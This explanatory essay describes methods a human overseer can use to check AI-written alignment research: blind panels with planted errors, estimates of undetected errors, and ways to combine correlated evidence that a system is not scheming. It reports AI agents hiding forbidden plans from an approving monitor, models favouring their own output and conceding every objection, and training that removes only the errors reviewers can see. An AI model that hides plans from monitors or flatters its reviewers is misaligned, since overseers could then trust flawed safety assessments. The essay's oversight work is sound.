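She starts by recruiting several people and models from different companies to review the paper without seeing each other's comments. They shouldn't know who wrote it. In Godlee's trial, hiding the authors' names did not help reviewers find errors, but it cut the odds that they recommended rejection by about half. If 40% of the reviewers who knew the names would reject a paper, about 25% of those who didn't would reject it. A reviewer who knows that an AI system wrote a paper may likewise be harsher or more lenient without reading it any more carefully. Models also tend to favour their own output, so the system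 that wrote the paper shouldn't be on the panel.

Before sending out the paper, the overseer plants errors of the kinds she is worried about. In a paper on deception, she could change "some false reports" to "all false reports", use "deceive" in a different sense in the conclusion than in the premises, or delete the reply to an obvious objection. A second expert should confirm that each change is an error. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the errors that a model had planted, only 33 were clearly valid. Every reviewer should get the same version, so that planted and real errors have the same number of readers. If one paper is too short to hide enough errors, she can spread them over several papers by the same AI system.

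Each reviewer must also list the five steps most likely to be wrong, in order, with a probability that each contains a serious flaw. This makes even an approving reviewer say where the paper is weakest, and it helps keep reviewers from focusing on minor issues, which people often reported as a fault in the AAAI reviews. To check the reviewers' calibration, the overseer can ask them about 20 further steps, ten clearly sound and ten that she has made clearly wrong. If the reviewers are overconfident on these, she should discount their confidence about the rest of the paper.

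The reviewers then revise their judgements using the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert opinion that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A coordinator collects everyone's estimates and reasons, circulates them without names, and asks for new estimates. This usually takes two or three rounds. Because the reviewers don't know who gave which answer, they have less reason to defer to a famous colleague.

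Suppose five reviewers put the probability that a definition of deception is correct at 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 30%. The fifth reviewer has thought of a counterexample. After the panel reads it, the estimates become 60%, 55%, 50%, 70% and 30%, so the median falls from 80% to 55%. If the fourth and fifth reviewers had moved to 80% without giving a reason, the panel would have agreed more without learning anything. The overseer should keep the first estimates and ask for the reason behind each change. For an important paper, she could run two separate panels, since even unanimous committees at NeurIPS sometimes contradicted each other.

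Finally, the AI system that wrote the paper answers the objections and revises the text. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, is combining authors' replies with revisions for its 2027 meeting (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). A reviewer who sees both can check whether a promised correction was made and whether the conclusion still follows. But a model may accept any objection, as models did when they kept repairing definitions that experts thought were fine. To test for this, the overseer can include a few clearly mistaken objections, such as one that misquotes the definition. If the system accepts those too, she can learn little from its concessions about which of the other objections are right.

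### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Suppose the panel reads several papers by one system, in which the overseer has planted 30 errors. The reviewers catch 18 of them, or 60%, and also find 12 real errors that experts confirm. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the papers contain about

12/0.6 = 20

real errors, of which eight remain undetected. The experts' confirmation is essential. If the reviewers had flagged 18 supposed errors and six were false alarms, skipping that step would have given an estimate of 30.

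With only 30 planted errors, the detection rate is uncertain. Its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/30) ≈ 0.09, so the range within two standard errors of 60% is 42% to 78%. The total number of real errors could then be anywhere from about 15 to 29. This range doesn't account for chance in how many real errors the reviewers found.

The estimate can also be wrong if real errors are of different kinds from the planted ones. Suppose 20 of the planted errors were slips in wording or logic, of which the panel caught 16, and ten were flawed definitions, of which it caught two. The overall rate is still 60%. But if the 12 real errors consist of eight slips and four flawed definitions, the better estimate is

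8/0.8 + 4/0.2 = 30.

Of the 18 undetected errors, 16 would be flawed definitions. Litvak suggests this kind of correction for real papers, but points out that it fails for any type of error no system can catch. If the panel finds none of the planted omissions and no real ones, the overseer has no basis for estimating how many real omissions there are.

An overseer can use these totals to measure overconfidence. Suppose the papers make 100 claims, each with 90% confidence, and each error makes a different claim wrong. If the 12 known errors are the only ones, 88% of the claims are right and the system is overconfident by two percentage points. If there are 20 errors, it is overconfident by 10 points, and if there are 30, by 20 points. An overseer who counts only the errors her reviewers found could therefore conclude that a badly overconfident system is almost perfectly calibrated.

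The method ecologists use to estimate animal populations can also estimate the number of errors in a paper, without planting any. Suppose one reviewer finds ten errors, another finds eight, and five are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 16 (10 × 8/5). This assumes that the reviewers search independently. If both tend to find the easy errors, or miss the same kinds of error, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

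Real errors may well be harder to find than planted ones. A planted error usually contradicts the text around it, because the rest of the paper depended on the original wording. An author who makes a mistake builds the rest of the paper on it, so nothing looks out of place. She has also had a chance to correct the errors she could see. If an AI system checked its own draft, the remaining errors are ones it tends to miss, and other models may miss them too. Nguyen and colleagues add that a model asked to plant errors may choose ones that models notice easily. If real errors are only half as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers caught 30% of them, and the total number of real errors is 40 instead of 20.

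To check this, the overseer can test her reviewers on mistakes that nobody planted. Son and colleagues did so in SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of errors in published papers. Dycke and Gurevych caution that tests based on retracted papers often involve problems such as plagiarised figures, which reviewers can't detect from the paper alone. GPT-5's false proofs in combinatorial optimisation would be closer to what an overseer needs, and so would earlier conceptual papers in which experts found a flaw that the author came to accept. If the reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 35% of unplanted ones, she should use the lower figure. That figure may still be too high, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has noticed.

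### Too many papers and too little time

AI systems can write papers much faster than people can review them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. Its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC lists 1,665 submissions for that year. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, submissions to ICLR rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

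Busy reviewers may also be more lenient. Cortes and Lawrence found that NeurIPS 2014 reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter and gave higher scores, though with less confidence. Nguyen and colleagues cite a model by Liu and Tan in which overwork makes reviewing less accurate, giving weak papers a better chance of acceptance. Researchers then submit more weak papers, which leaves reviewers with even less time.

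An overseer with 100 AI-written papers and enough experts to review ten thoroughly should choose the ten at random. If six contain a serious error, she can estimate that around 60% of all the papers do, though with so small a sample the true figure could easily be 30% or 85%. She would learn less from superficial reviews of all 100, because she wouldn't know how many errors the reviewers had missed.

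When time is short, reviewers may rely more on whether a paper reads like good work in their field. AI systems learned to write from published papers, so their papers may read that way even if the arguments are unsound. Reviewers can also react to wording that has nothing to do with quality. When Dycke and Gurevych made their harmless changes, the AI reviews of the original and altered papers shared only about 27% to 57% of their points, depending on the system. To test whether style is affecting the reviews, the overseer can give half of her reviewers a plain-language version with the same argument. If they catch 70% of the planted errors and the others catch 40%, the original style probably makes mistakes harder to spot, provided there are enough errors to rule out chance.

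STOC's programme committee worries that people can now use AI to make progress on important problems without understanding the problem or the result. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the main ideas. The *Author Video Instructions* say that the video can't correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

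An overseer could similarly ask whoever submits an AI-written paper to explain its argument. She should also ask questions in person, since an AI system could have written the script for a video explanation. If the paper defines deception, she might describe a new case and ask whether the definition covers it and why. If nobody can answer, probably no person has checked the argument properly, and she should give little weight to the paper's confidence. A good answer shows only that someone understands the argument, since a committed two-boxer can explain the case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem without accepting it.

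## Combining correlated evidence into one judgement

An overseer who has tested a paper in several ways, or read several papers on the same question, has to combine the results into one judgement. If the results share a cause, such as a common assumption, treating them as independent can make her far too confident, even if she has judged each one correctly.

### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that this mistake could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous AI system. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems does the alignment research for the next. People or AI systems then combine the research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If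 the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys that system, which starts work on its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that looks convincing but is wrong. They assume that the first system isn't scheming, so nobody is sabotaging the research. They also set aside the case where the research openly fails, because the developer would then know that it had no solution.

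Nobody can safely test whether a system would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious harm. Researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and someone has to judge how much each result shows about the real system and then combine many such results. Neither task has clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in both. An AI system that learns from human ratings of such work will tend to repeat the raters' mistakes, and human reviewers will tend to miss them again.

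Other sciences face the same difficulty but usually have time to recover. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and the theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. But if a safety assessment is overconfident, the developer might deploy a scheming system before anyone finds the error.

### Ten papers with one assumption

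One of their examples involves ten papers that each provide evidence that a system is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming. One such report favours safety by 3 to 1. If the papers are independent, the ratios multiply, and ten reports of "safe" favour safety by

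3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1.

An overseer who started with even odds would put the chance of scheming at about 0.002%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same framework for understanding AI behaviour, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. If it is, each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 whether or not the system is scheming. For a safe system, the probability of ten "safe" reports is still 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. For a scheming system, it is now

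0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035.

The ratio falls to about 10 to 1, and the chance of scheming rises to about 9%, more than 5,000 times the earlier figure. Ten papers using a sound framework would almost never all miss a scheming system, so if the system is scheming, the framework is almost certainly wrong.

Adding papers that use the same framework barely helps. Three papers give a ratio of 7.5 to 1, and ten or even a thousand give 10 to 1, because the ratio in this model can't exceed 1/q, where q is the probability that the framework is wrong. But adding one paper that uses a different framework that also has a 10% chance of being wrong raises the ratio to 25 to 1, if the two frameworks fail independently.

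Unanimous evidence can even reduce confidence, as in the earlier example of judges who all fell for the same fallacy. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses police line-ups in which several witnesses all pick the suspect. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, and 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses usually pick him whether or not he is guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of his guilt to 95%.

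Additional unanimous papers can also reduce confidence if a wrong framework makes them report "safe" every time rather than 90% of the time. The ratio then peaks at 6.4 to 1 with four papers and falls to 4.1 to 1 with ten and 2.1 to 1 with twenty. Twenty sound papers about a safe system would all report "safe" only 12% of the time, so an overseer who sees no dissent among that many papers should suspect the framework.

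The result depends heavily on the 10%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest how to think about such a figure. They point out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

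Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by asking separately whether its background theory is adequate, whether the model built on that theory is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. If an overseer assigns these probabilities of 95%, 96% and 99%, the argument has a 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 90% chance of being sound. Ord and colleagues also cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. Even a 0.1% chance that the framework is wrong would limit the ten papers' combined support to less than 1,000 to 1.

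Whether a framework for understanding AI behaviour is right is itself a conceptual question, so the overseer should report the result for several values of q. When q is 5%, the chance of scheming is about 5%, and when q is 30%, it is about 23%.

### Whether AI errors are harder to find

People also share assumptions and overlook mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the problem to be worse with AI research, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

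Optimisation pressure is the tendency of training to remove the errors that raters notice and leave the rest. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch half of the total: 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Training then removes 90 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones. At the same detection rates, reviewers now catch 26 of the remaining 100. An overseer who still assumes that they catch half will think that 26 errors remain undetected, when the true number is 74. The papers have improved, but her confidence in the reviews is much less justified than before.

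There is some direct evidence that AI agents work against their reviewers. When Chen and colleagues had agents devise methods for reducing alignment failures, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In eight of the 39, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that approved proposals. None of the eight methods reached the top three in its ranking. The monitor may have missed other cheating, and the results don't show that training for human approval caused the behaviour.

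AI systems may also make alien mistakes, which people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. There is little evidence that such mistakes are common. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents found ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The researchers described some of the agents' ideas as alien but most as intuitive and simple. An odd mistake can also be easy to see once someone looks in the right place, as with the file name.

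There is stronger evidence that AI research is highly correlated. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy took the same basic approach, as did 95% of those for reducing power-seeking. Wen and colleagues found that agents with no assigned direction soon converged on a few ideas, and that giving each agent a different starting point prevented this. Projects that use the same method don't necessarily make the same mistakes, and neither study measured how much human teams would have converged. But language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers, so an overseer has good reason to expect correlated errors in AI research.

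The volume of research makes correlations harder to track. Ten papers form 45 pairs, while 1,601 form about 1.3 million. Even checking every pair isn't enough, as Bowkis and colleagues note. Suppose that either exactly one of three papers is wrong or all three are, and that these four possibilities are equally likely. Each paper is then wrong half the time, and any two are independent, so an overseer who checked only pairs would estimate a 12.5% chance that all three are right, when the actual chance is zero.

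Finally, future alignment research may rest on arguments that no human can follow, though this is mostly a prediction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study by Wen and colleagues, reports that people can still interpret what the agents did and why, but warns that this might change. Software could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has software that can do the same for an argument about what deception is.

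### Reasons for optimism

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. Since the system's abilities would be close to theirs, they could read and understand its work. Leike also thinks researchers can make much of the work measurable, for example with automated audits that use one model to try to make another misbehave.

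Joe Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that much alignment research looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This is less reassuring about conceptual research, where fewer experiments can reveal mistakes.

Recent results support the optimists on measurable problems. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of ten alignment failures, close to the 72% scored by the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

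Even when a result can be measured, someone must judge where else it applies. In Wen and colleagues' study, the agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve on the main task. Two human researchers had recovered 23% after a week of adapting earlier methods. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A safety assessment based only on the 97% would have been far too optimistic.

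Leike acknowledges that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria. He suggests, among other things, letting models try many things and then replicating the most interesting results many times. This should remove lucky results, but it can't correct an assumption that all the replications share. A commenter on his post adds that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model, or by several closely related ones, would lack this protection.

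In the LessWrong discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, another commenter expects people to know that AI research contains errors and to discount it, so that the main problem is a large amount of weak evidence, with only some miscalibration. But it matters how people apply the discount. Suppose an overseer reduces each paper's ratio from 3 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. Ten papers then favour safety by 58 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1, but 28 papers exceed the original figure. If the papers share an assumption, discounting each one separately only delays the mistake, so she has to limit the weight of the whole group.

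### Tools for tracking dependencies

A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain claims depend on one another. Each claim is a node, with arrows leading to it from the claims that affect it, and a table gives its probability for every combination of those claims being true or false. In the example of the ten papers, each report has an arrow from the claim that the system is scheming and another from the claim that the framework is right. The overseer enters the ten reports, and the network calculates the 9% chance of scheming.

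Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing this technique from safety engineering. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, agree that such networks make dependencies explicit, but they report that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities. Each report in the example has two arrows and needs four probabilities. Adding five more shared assumptions would raise that to 128 per report, or 1,280 for the ten papers.

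A network also leaves out any dependency nobody has thought of. One of the LessWrong commenters compares the problem to the formula banks used before 2008 to price bundles of mortgages. Analysts had estimated the correlations from a period when house prices only rose, so the formula failed when prices fell.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose using sets of related events with known outcomes to test whether AI systems can combine correlated evidence. Suppose a model gives each of two flights from the same airport a 30% chance of being late. If it treats them as independent, it will give a 9% chance that both are late. If both are late in 20 of 100 such cases, because storms delay many flights at once, the model has underestimated the correlation. A consistency check would not detect this error, since any chance from 0% to 30% that both are late is compatible with the two separate forecasts.

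They also propose condensing a large body of research into a few new papers that people can check. A second AI system would read only these papers and try to predict the original research's conclusions, and the condensed version would be scored on how accurate the predictions were. This would give reviewers less to read and might make a shared assumption easier to notice. But if the original research rests on a wrong framework, a condensed version that reproduces its wrong conclusions will get a high score.

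In a red-team exercise, one group has an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers and another group tries to find them with AI help. An overseer could use this to test for shared errors, for example by corrupting a dataset that five papers use and seeing whether the second group notices that all five results are now unreliable. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar plan to give safety researchers faulty AI outputs without telling them, on the theory that people who miss simple flaws will probably miss complex ones. It now concludes that the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

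Software could also list the assumptions and datasets that different projects share. A LessWrong commenter who has been building such a tool hasn't yet found a version worth switching to.

### A worked audit

Every figure in this audit is invented for illustration. An AI system has written a paper proposing a definition of deception. The paper's wording implies that the definition is almost certainly correct, and when the overseer asks in a new conversation, the model gives a 90% probability that it is.

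She first specifies that the claim is right if the definition agrees with every verdict on which experts from opposing schools would agree. She then collects 80 claims about technical definitions from the system's other papers, each held with about 90% confidence, that experts have been able to settle. Sixty are right and 20 are wrong. She runs the same tests on these claims as on the new paper to learn how often each result occurs for right and wrong claims.

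| Test | Result for the paper | Main assumption | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy claims | 60 of 80 were right | The new claim resembles them | Start at 3 to 1 |
| Consistency checks | 90% when asked directly, 70% when calculated from related answers | The questions are related as she thinks | Multiply by 2/3 |
| Other models | Four of five accept the definition | They don't share a mistake | None |
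| Expert ratings | One serious objection without a good answer | The experts aren't just defending their own school | Multiply by 1/3 |
| Debate | The judge's confidence falls from 80% to 55% | The judge can recognise a good reply | Counted with the expert ratings |
| Peer review | Reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors and raise the same objection | Real errors are about as easy to find | Counted with the expert ratings |

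The multipliers come from the proxy claims. Experts found a serious unanswered objection to 12 of the 60 right claims (20%) and 12 of the 20 wrong ones (60%), so such an objection multiplies the odds by 20/60, or 1/3. A similar gap between direct and calculated answers appeared for 20% of the right claims and 30% of the wrong ones, which gives 2/3. The odds that the definition is right are therefore

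3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/3,

or a probability of 40%. This assumes that the contradiction and the objection are separate problems. The overseer checks the model's reasoning and finds that the contradiction concerns a different premise.

The experts, the debate judge and the reviewers all base their objections on the same case, in which a model says nothing false but leaves out a failed test. The experts disagree about whether such an omission is deception, so the case doesn't refute the definition outright. If the overseer counted the case three times, the probability would fall to about 7%. Ignoring correlations can make her too sceptical as well as too trusting.

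Four other models accepted the definition but the experts objected to it, and averaging their verdicts would hide why they disagree. The overseer shows the four models the disputed case, and three change their verdict. None of them changes it in response to a deliberately mistaken objection, so they aren't just agreeing with any criticism. They probably hadn't considered the case, so she gives their original approval no weight. If they had produced a reply that the experts accepted, she would have dropped the objection instead.

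The reviewers missed eight of the 20 planted errors, so they may well have missed real ones too. She doesn't lower the probability again for this, because the proxy claims included errors that reviewers had missed, and the starting odds already account for such errors.

The 40% is far from precise. With only 20 wrong claims among the proxies, chance variation in the multiplier for the objection could put the true figure anywhere from about 26% to 56%. The overseer also thinks there is a 20% chance that the proxies are a poor guide to this paper. In that case she has no idea how likely the claim is, so its probability could be anything from 0% to 100%. The full range therefore runs from

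0.8 × 26% ≈ 21% to 0.8 × 56% + 20% ≈ 65%.

She reports about 40%, with a range of roughly 20% to 65%, for a claim the system put at 90%. She also reports that answering the objection would change the figure most. If someone answers it and no other serious objection remains, its multiplier becomes 80%/40% = 2, because 80% of the right proxy claims and 40% of the wrong ones had no serious unanswered objection. The odds would then rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. More expert time on that one case would therefore help more than another round of reviews.

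### When no estimate can be given

An overseer may have to leave out the number, as happened in a review of a Google DeepMind safety case. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the review of this argument, which took about four person-months. As in the example of the ten papers, the reviewers asked whether each body of evidence would be more likely if the claim it supported were true than if it were false. They published no ratios because the probabilities were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities.

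Instead, they used five grades, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". The tests gave moderate confirmation that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. An overseer can similarly grade the evidence separately for a narrow claim and for the broader one readers care about.

She should give no estimate if she can't specify what would make the claim right. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its argument, and had to adopt their own definition before continuing. She should also give no estimate if it would depend mainly on an assumption she can't support. If the chance that her proxies are a poor guide might be 60% instead of 20%, a central figure of 40% becomes a range from 16% to 76%, even before she allows for the small sample. If panels from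 opposing schools reach 15% and 80%, she should report both figures instead of a single estimate.

In these cases she can still report which tests she ran, what each assumed, and which objections remain unanswered. She may not need an estimate to decide. If a safety argument requires the definition to be at least 95% likely to be correct, and every set of assumptions she finds plausible puts that probability below 80%, she can reject the argument without choosing between the sets of assumptions.
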